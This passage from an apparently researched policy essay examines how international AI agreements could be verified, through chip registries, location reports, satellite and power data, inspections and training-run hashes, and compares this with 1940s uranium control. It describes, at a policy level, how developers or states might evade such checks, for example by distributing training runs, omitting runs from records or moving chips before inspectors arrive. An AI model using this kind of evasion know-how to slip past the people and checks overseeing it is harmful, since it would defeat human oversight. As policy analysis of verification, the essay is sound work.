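| Today's algorithms, H100 chips | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 1.3 million chips, 1,800 MW |
| Today's algorithms, Blackwell chips | 13,000 chips, 26 MW | 514,000 chips, 1,030 MW |
| Two years of better algorithms, Blackwell | 1,600 chips, 3 MW | 64,000 chips, 129 MW |
| Four years of better algorithms, Blackwell | 200 chips, 0.4 MW | 8,000 chips, 16 MW |

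The result depends heavily on the halving time, which Ho and colleagues put at between 5 and 14 months. After four years, the 10^26 run would still need about 1,200 chips with a halving time of 14 months, but only 17 with one of 5 months. The table also leaves out any further improvement in chips.

A developer could also try to hide a training run by spreading it over time and across several sites. Spread over a year and ten sites, the 10^26 run would need about 320 Blackwell chips and 0.6 megawatts at each site with today's algorithms. The links between sites would slow training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that cheats will try highly distributed training if states ban large runs.

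A fixed threshold therefore becomes less useful every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower it whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but it would also bring in more and more ordinary computing, much as poorer ore would have widened the area uranium surveyors had to cover. A rule that applied to 200 chips would reach many universities and medium-sized companies.

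The most detailed recent plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out small sites. It describes how a state could check that its rivals have described their declared computing honestly and have no undeclared computing on that scale. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people.

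### Registries and chips that report where they are

A registry would list each advanced chip by serial number and record every change of owner. Its operator would learn how much compute each company and country had, which many of them keep secret, but not how they used it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add checks on buyers and a chain of custody from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests starting the count by monitoring chip factories, or with declarations that inspectors then check. Declarations would be essential for the millions of chips already sold.

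American export controls provide some evidence of how well sales records work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so sellers already have to ask who is buying. According to Gomes, smugglers still falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke up the network. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, a sixth of the number in the H100 example.

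Congress was investigating another case in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that legislators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through its customer Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Earlier in the year he had told an interviewer that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed. Even an accurate count would be out of date once someone moved the chips.

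Chipmakers could track chips after sale by having them report their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be in Texas unless someone has extracted its key. The server's operator, probably the chipmaker or the exporting government, learns roughly which country the chip is in.

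The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on chips covered by export controls. That December Nvidia said it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Neither would work on a chip that its owner has disconnected. A chip that stops reporting is grounds for suspicion, but it may also be broken, so someone would have to check in person.

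### Satellites and electricity

Anyone can buy satellite photographs of a data centre. Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits and other public documents, to estimate the power of the largest American sites, partly by counting the cooling units outside. The photographs show when a building went up and roughly how much heat it can remove, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing, so an AI data centre can be hard to tell from one that stores video. Baker and colleagues treat satellite photographs only as a supplement to their six layers.

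Photographs are also more useful for the larger sites in the table. A gigawatt site is among the largest industrial projects in any country, and its owner could hardly conceal it. A 26-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. At 0.4 megawatts, the chips would fit into three racks in an existing office or factory, although they would use about thirteen times as much power as the centrifuge plant in the earlier calculation.

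Electricity companies know more, because they have to plan for large customers and can measure each one's hourly use. A national regulator could ask them for the figures, but a foreign inspector would have to rely on what the host government handed over or estimate the load from outside. A data centre's owner could avoid the grid by installing gas turbines, as some AI companies already do, but analysts could then look for the turbines' heat and fuel supply.

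### Visits and the number of racks

Inspectors could start visiting data centres without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes visits in which they count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves the building. They would see the type of chip and the design of the power, cooling and network equipment, but not the models, provided that the owner kept the inspectors away from the screens and cables.

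Counting is manageable even at the largest sites. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so the 13,000-chip site has about 180 racks, and a small team could look at all of them. The site with half a million chips has more than 7,000. There, inspectors could open racks at random. If one rack in a hundred differed from the declaration, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the wrong racks about 95 per cent of the time:

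1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The sample has to be random and unknown to the owner in advance. A few days' work would then give a fairly reliable count of the declared chips, but no information about another building fifty kilometres away.

### Records that inspectors can check without seeing the model

A count shows what a site can do, but inspectors enforcing a limit on training would also need to know what the site had done. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out, and a lot of later work builds on it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

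After the training run, the inspector picks a stretch of it at random. A computer that both sides trust loads the saved copy of the model from the start of that stretch, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the hash of the next copy. A match is good evidence that this part of the run happened as described. By checking enough stretches, the inspector learns how many operations the run took and whether the developer followed agreed rules about data or testing, without the model ever leaving the trusted computer.

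In practice, the two sides would have to build and guard a cluster that neither could tamper with. Repeating a calculation on many chips does not always give exactly the same answer, so the comparison would have to allow for small differences. A dishonest developer might also design code or data to pass the test while doing something else, a problem that Baker and colleagues list among the open research challenges.

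The developer could also leave a run out of the records. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to do "compute accounting", in which power meters and other sensors provide an estimate of the work done at the site, and the declared runs have to add up to it. Inspectors account for ore and nuclear fuel in a similar way, and measurement error causes the same problem. Accounting works much better at small sites than at the largest ones. If the estimate for the 4 × 10^27 site were wrong by 5 per cent, the gap would be 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to hide two runs of the size in the first example.

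Network taps would narrow that gap by copying the data passing between chips and checking it against the declared work. A family of designs called FlexHEG would put the checking equipment in a sealed enclosure with the chip. Owners could fit some taps and sensors to chips they already have, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

Alternatively, the chips themselves could log what they do. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view, and some chips already have related security features. But each government would have to trust chips that the other side's companies had designed or made, and might have to replace older chips that were not secure. A government could probably evade the hardware layers unless they were researched and tested much more.

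Gomes recommends hardware checks for another purpose. He wants countries without large data centres to keep access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and thinks this would be safer if chips could prove what they were running. An international body with functions like the IAEA's would help run the system. Older chips without the feature would remain outside it for years.

### Talking to the people who do the work

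Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, and some of them might report a violation. Three of the layers proposed by Baker and colleagues are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying by national intelligence agencies. States could start these sooner than the hardware checks. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie, and an inspector cannot measure any of these. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own government, which might be the one breaking the agreement.

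An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can learn far more than one who visits to ask questions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment staff. They would check safety practices and report incidents. They would also track figures such as how the company divides its compute between uses, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents, the last two of which satellites and power meters could not measure.

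METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had this kind of access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, its researchers could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

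This arrangement can work for a reader who trusts METR. A rival government would have to accept the conclusion largely on trust, because it could see neither the evidence nor how the evaluators interpreted it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What is in use and what is still a design

| Check | Available in late 2026 | Missing for an agreement between states |
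|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Companies' own records and export licences | A shared registry that includes chips already sold |
| Location reports | Optional software from Nvidia | Keys and servers that rival governments both trust |
| Satellites and electricity | Commercial photographs, utilities' meters | Access to foreign utilities' figures |
| Visits | Counting, cameras and seals | A right of entry |
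| Records of training runs | Some security features in chips | Tested sensors and taps, and a trusted cluster |
| Interviews and resident evaluators | Outside assessments that companies invite | Access that a company or government cannot withdraw |

Visits are the most obvious case in which the tools work and only the legal right is missing. Even with a treaty, inspectors could not check records of training runs until engineers finished the equipment.

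The rules closest to taking effect are domestic. Under them, evaluators work for a government that can fine the company, and the same courts and secrecy laws bind both sides. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and abroad. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, while legislators were still learning what the auditors do. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

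The European Union is a partial exception to the domestic pattern. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a powerful model to evaluate it, even if the model belongs to an American company that sells it in Europe. The company can in principle avoid evaluation by leaving the European market, whereas a state bound by an inspection treaty could not avoid inspection so easily.

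Congress has three serious bills before it, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the inspecting:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the company used them internally or released them.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing.
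- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating work inside the laboratory. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, a discussion draft followed in December. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models. The office could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

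Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. If compute requirements keep halving every eight months, developers will by then need only about a fifth as many operations for the same result, so a compute limit written into law today would already be too loose.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not need a licence. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised a revision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later set out principles for legislation that go further on access. Among these principles, Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*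 resident evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

### Limits on the model instead of the chips

In late November OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. On 23 November Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the technical suggestion, made by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. A week later *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the general case. It called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*,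 read this as a fancy way of saying that there would be no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that could not demonstrate the safeguards would have to stop, but the proposal does not specify who would judge the demonstration.

Pachocki suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower figures mean better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be generally more capable.

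A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on compute, does not need to be revised when algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with an eighth of the operations, the model's perplexity still reflects that performance. However, an inspector cannot estimate perplexity from a satellite photograph or a power bill. Somebody has to run the model on a test text, which requires access to the model and confidence that the developer has not trained it on that text or kept a better model elsewhere.

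Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he thinks loss is an inadequate basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

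This last objection is serious for verification, because an inspector could find a model's loss within the agreed limit and later training could still make the model much more capable. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss, which would help if the companies could agree on them. For now, each company would apply the limits to itself, and the figures both have published come from their own staff.

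## Sovereignty objections to AI inspection, and how far the uranium comparison holds

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet and data, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers to comply with American export limits. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, according to Fortune (2025).

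The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act eleven weeks earlier, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Beijing was therefore objecting to a check that did not yet exist. Its statement also conflated location reporting with backdoors and remote off switches. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a chip can report its location without containing either. An off switch would be the more serious loss, because a foreign government could use it to stop Chinese computers in a crisis. The Chinese government also wanted buyers to move to Chinese chips, so the complaint suited its industrial policy. Still, a buyer cannot easily check everything inside a foreign-designed chip and has to trust some of the company's assurances.

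### Washington, Beijing and the states without chips

Eight weeks later the United States raised its own sovereignty objection. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* describes the American position as national control over AI policy. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated the refusal in New Delhi and warned other countries against international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". Vyshinsky had attacked the majority plan in similar terms in 1948, when the United States was defending it.

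Nobody had put an inspection treaty before the Security Council. The closest thing was a request from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) that agreements between countries that distrust each other would need new verification technology, as nuclear agreements had. Kratsios rejected control by an international organisation, which leaves open whether the United States would accept a direct agreement with China.

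After a summit in Washington in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported plans for a dialogue between the United States and China to meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

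In public, China sounds more willing than the United States. Its vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu called for a consensus on global AI governance at the same Security Council meeting. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But Stalin also endorsed strict international control in 1946, so China's general support is little evidence of which buildings it would open to inspectors.

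Governments without chip industries have mostly complained about being left out. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted more global governance to limit the power of a few countries and private companies.

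These countries would lose little secrecy to inspectors, because they have few sites to inspect. Gomes cites a study that found that public cloud companies offered the kind of chip used for AI in only 30 countries. They would object to rules that fixed the present distribution of chips. A rule announced by the Biden administration in January 2025 came close to doing this by limiting chip exports to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, and Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that it had put India in a "second tier". In 1948 India had been willing to accept inspection of its thorium but not international ownership of it, and a government in its position might well make the same distinction for chips.

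### The companies, and an American right to audit

Nvidia's main worry about tracking is that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told NBC News that hurried legislation "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", and has also called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, disputes this. He said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

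Foster was promoting his own bill and had nothing in writing. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced new export-control measures. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported them just before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in Congress. One will require foreign companies that rent out Nvidia's chips to install its tracking software, which can support audits by the American government. That makes it hard to argue that software tracking is infeasible. The argument about trust is better, and the Chinese summons is evidence for it.

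AI developers worry instead that a visitor will learn how they build their models. This is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's published assessment. Anthropic had chosen METR and let it see the evidence, and would presumably show a foreign inspector much less.

The Chip Security Act has moved close to becoming law. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that Congress might add to the defence bill it passes every year. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

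Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the act that the House committee approved. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one, but not for chips that stay in the United States. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's approved location.

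The first legal basis for inspecting AI hardware in other countries may therefore be an American condition of sale. A buyer could refuse it only by using other chips, few of which are as good. Another measure in the package would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the checks on those chips would mainly affect buyers in third countries. Gromyko complained in the 1940s that controls would reach Soviet ore before American bombs, whereas this bill would never apply controls to American data centres.

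### Owning ore and licensing chips

Three demands in the majority plan have fairly close counterparts in proposals for AI.

| Demand in the majority plan | Counterpart for AI | What the inspected party would lose | Would the United States be bound equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency owns mined ore and applies quotas | Ownership, licensing or registration of chips | Freedom to buy, sell and expand | Under a treaty, formally; under its own export law, no |
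| Surveys for hidden mines and plants | Searches for undeclared data centres | Secrecy about its total compute and its most valuable sites | Formally, but it has less left to hide |
| Entry to plants, by consent or warrant | Entry to data centres and laboratories | Model weights, methods and customers' data | Formally, but it has more secrets to lose |

International ownership of chips would be far more expensive than ownership of ore. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In 1944 the Anglo-American Trust set out to corner the world's uranium with $25 million, which is less than half a billion dollars in today's money. The four companies' planned spending for one year is about 1,500 times that adjusted sum. Not all of the spending goes on chips, but an international agency could hardly afford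 even a small share of them, and governments would have to seize the rest.

Under the majority plan, international ownership of uranium made withholding ore a violation in itself. A registry could do the same for chips without changing who owns them. If a treaty required every advanced chip to be registered, an unregistered chip would be a violation regardless of its owner or intended use. This applies the consultants' 1946 rule, "not the motive but the operation", to an object that is much easier to count. A small number of factories make these chips and have records of their output, so an inspector can subtract the registered chips from the total to find how many are missing.

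Small errors would still matter. Suppose that the factories have made 10 million chips of the Blackwell type and that the registry has lost track of 1 per cent of them:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 missing chips

That is more than seven times the 13,000 chips in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. The registry would have to account for 99.87 per cent of all chips to keep the number missing below 13,000. Export records fall some way short of that standard, and on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with its chips into China. A registry would also have to include chips from China's own factories, which American sales records don't cover, so Beijing would have to let foreigners count chips there.

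Ownership would also have let the agency decide where the ore went, and allocating chips in the same way raises the larger question of sovereignty. By estimates Gomes cites, a treaty that froze American and Chinese computing at its present level would preserve a five-to-one American lead. Capping both countries at China's level would require the United States to shut down four-fifths of its capacity. China seems very unlikely to sign the first treaty, or the United States the second. The delegates of 1947 had the same trouble with uranium and never agreed on figures.

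Licensing could be narrower than this, covering only the largest clusters and leaving ordinary companies alone. Each country would still give foreigners a vote on whether its leading companies could expand. This was the Soviet Union's economic objection, and the United States would now have a stronger reason to raise it because most of these companies are American.

### Searching for mines and for data centres

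Anyone can already buy a satellite photograph of a gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia or Texas, so owners would lose little from a treaty that confirmed where such sites are.

A government would lose more if inspectors counted all its chips. A complete count in China would show the United States how far smuggling and domestic production had made up for export controls. A low total would show that the controls were working, and a high one would give investigators a reason to look for smuggling routes. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to hide its uranium in 1946. American companies disclose much more about their data centres, in building permits and reports to shareholders, so the same rules would make China give up more secrecy than the United States, as they would have the Soviet Union.

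The old concern that inspection would identify military targets also arises with AI. In a 2025 review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by being able to attack one another's AI infrastructure. If a general staff adopted this idea, an inspector's list of data centres and their power supplies would be a target list, much as Blackett said a list of Soviet factories would be.

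Baker argues that states managed similar or worse fears in the nuclear case, since nearly all agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. This is a good precedent for civilian sites. But Baker wrote in 2023, before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian plants that had been under inspection. A government with powerful enemies might now find the precedent less reassuring.

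Inspectors looking for data centres could search a smaller area than geologists looking for low-grade uranium ore. A large data centre needs a heavy electricity supply and a lot of cooling, so inspectors could rule out most of the countryside. They would lose this advantage if a training run were small enough to fit in an office.

Chips are also easy to move, unlike a mine. The site with 13,000 Blackwell chips has about 180 racks, each weighing roughly 1.4 tonnes:

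180 × 1.4 ≈ 250 tonnes

About thirteen lorries carrying 20 tonnes each could remove the chips. The empty hall, with its thick cables and excess cooling, would look suspicious but would not show what the chips had been doing. Silicon leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors look for. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour controls on compute, similarly caution that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

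Inspectors would have to arrive before lorries could take the chips away, so they would need a right to visit on a few hours' notice. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because an owner who knows when a "periodic" audit is due can prepare for it. Inspectors could search fewer places than the surveyors of 1947, but they would have to gain access much faster.

### Entering plants and entering laboratories

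An inspector in a uranium separation plant might learn a good deal about its design, but could not take the plant itself. If he took some of the uranium, the accounts would eventually show the loss. The most valuable product of an AI laboratory is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The laboratory would still have the original after an inspector copied it, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The methods behind the model can be even easier to take, since a good engineer could remember an important change to a training procedure and describe it to colleagues at home.

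This is probably the biggest difference between the two cases, although Soviet spies did steal designs from the Manhattan Project. Hatz summarises Ord's conclusion that an AI project with equally strict security would lose its key ideas at a similar rate. But the Soviet Union needed four more years to build mines and reactors before it could use the stolen designs. A country that already has enough chips could run a stolen model the same day.

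Inspection of laboratories can, in principle, be made narrower. Shavit's scheme is meant to let an inspector compare hashes on a trusted computer without ever handling the weights. Baker thinks such methods could largely meet the owners' concerns. Owners might still worry about having inspectors or their equipment close to sensitive information, but he notes that states accepted this risk in the nuclear case. He may be underrating the difference between the two cases, because a thief could gain much more from a few minutes connected to a server than from a few minutes beside a reactor. The equipment for such inspections is also unfinished, so for now a laboratory would have to search and watch inspectors, much as a missile factory did in 1988.

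A data centre is also harder to open to inspectors than a laboratory because it often handles other organisations' work. A cloud company may run a hospital's records, a bank's payments and a training run in the same building. The Chinese regulator cited three laws on data and personal information when it summoned Nvidia, and it could cite them again if a foreign inspector asked to attach a sensor to the network. The large American cloud companies also sell computing to the Pentagon. An exemption for military work would be even easier to abuse than the one the majority refused in 1947, because an owner can change what a chip is doing without any change an inspector could see. Without an exemption, each government would have to let its rival's inspectors into buildings that its armed forces use.

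Private ownership complicates ratification but need not prevent it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The American law that carries out the treaty requires a warrant if the owner refuses. It also lets the president turn away inspectors for national security reasons. If Congress put the same clause in a law carrying out an AI treaty, the president could use it to keep inspectors out of almost any leading AI laboratory, because the government increasingly regards such laboratories' models as important to national security.

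In laboratory inspections, the two sides' interests are largely the reverse of what they were in 1946. The United States would have lost little from equal access then. Today American companies have the most advanced models and keep the weights secret. Several Chinese companies have published theirs, including the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which Gomes discusses. An inspector could not steal weights that are already public, though he might learn about the data and methods behind those models, or about better models the companies have not released. The United States would therefore have more to lose than China from equal access to laboratories, and its government has already said that it wants no international control.

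### What scholars take from 1946

In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe draw one hopeful lesson from the deadlock, which is that a frightening new technology can briefly make very ambitious proposals respectable, as the bomb did between 1944 and 1951. They add that secrecy damages governments' own deliberations as well as trust between them. They generalise cautiously because they have only one case.

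According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies, while admitting that it would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent. The later history of uranium is evidence against this proposal, because ownership was one of the first parts of the majority plan that governments gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also propose a lighter scheme called "NPT+". A limited number of states would have advanced AI, under agreed norms of use, and would share the benefits with others. This would need less intrusive inspection, but it would formally divide countries into those with advanced AI and those without, which is what Somalia and Sierra Leone complained about.

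Boudreaux and colleagues think the problem in 1946 was fairness. In Hatz's summary, they argue that a rival will never regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of a stable balance. The chip figures support their first point, since almost any limit based on present holdings would favour the United States. However, parity alone is not enough to secure agreement on inspections, since the superpowers reached it long before they agreed to the missile inspections of 1987.

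Baker is the most optimistic about verification. He concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that states prepare by developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips and a modest first system that they can expand later. His evidence is that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

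This is sensible advice, but states were slow to fill gaps in nuclear inspection. The IAEA took 25 years to add the Additional Protocol to its standard agreement. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of more than 100 billion in 25 years. The trend will surely not last that long, but an AI agreement would need its first major repair in less than five years. Baker partly anticipates this problem by asking for powers that would let inspectors close gaps quickly once governments wanted to. He also concedes that states are less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons.

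### The case against the analogy

Hatz collects several criticisms from Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, Scharre, Sepasspour, Stewart and others. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a bomb is a weapon. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and companies, not governments, lead its development. Experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

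The first point is a better argument against banning AI than against inspecting it. The delegates of 1947 also planned to inspect a whole industry, not just a weapon. But AI is already part of the economy, while civilian atomic power was still a forecast. Kratsios spoke of a billion people using American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. An inspector who halted a reactor in 1947 would have affected few people, but a mistaken order to halt a large data centre could interrupt hospitals and businesses in dozens of countries.

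Advocates of compute controls would respond to the point about detection by proposing that inspectors check chips instead of software. This works for large training runs but does nothing about a model that someone has already copied. Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel for that risk.

The disagreement about danger is harder to answer. In 1946 nobody at the United Nations doubted what an atomic bomb could do. At the Security Council in 2025, the American speaker called concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. A government that takes this view has little reason to give up any sovereignty to reduce those risks. A serious accident may narrow the disagreement, but the delegates of 1946 failed to agree on atomic control even after two cities had been destroyed.

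Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that most of its uses don't depend on close similarity. It gives scholars a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, shows them what failed, and widens the range of policies they are willing to discuss. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

An analogy can be useful whether the cases are alike or different, but that is a fairly low standard, because such an analogy cannot help a negotiator choose between two proposals. That choice requires comparing the cases one demand at a time, and the results differ. Chips are easier to account for than ore, a hidden data centre is easier to empty than a mine, and a dishonest inspector could do more harm to an AI laboratory than to a uranium plant. Hatz finds that early writers mostly compared AI with the 1940s, while recent ones prefer the IAEA and the later arms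 treaties, and suggests that the most relevant analogy may be changing faster than scholars can study it.
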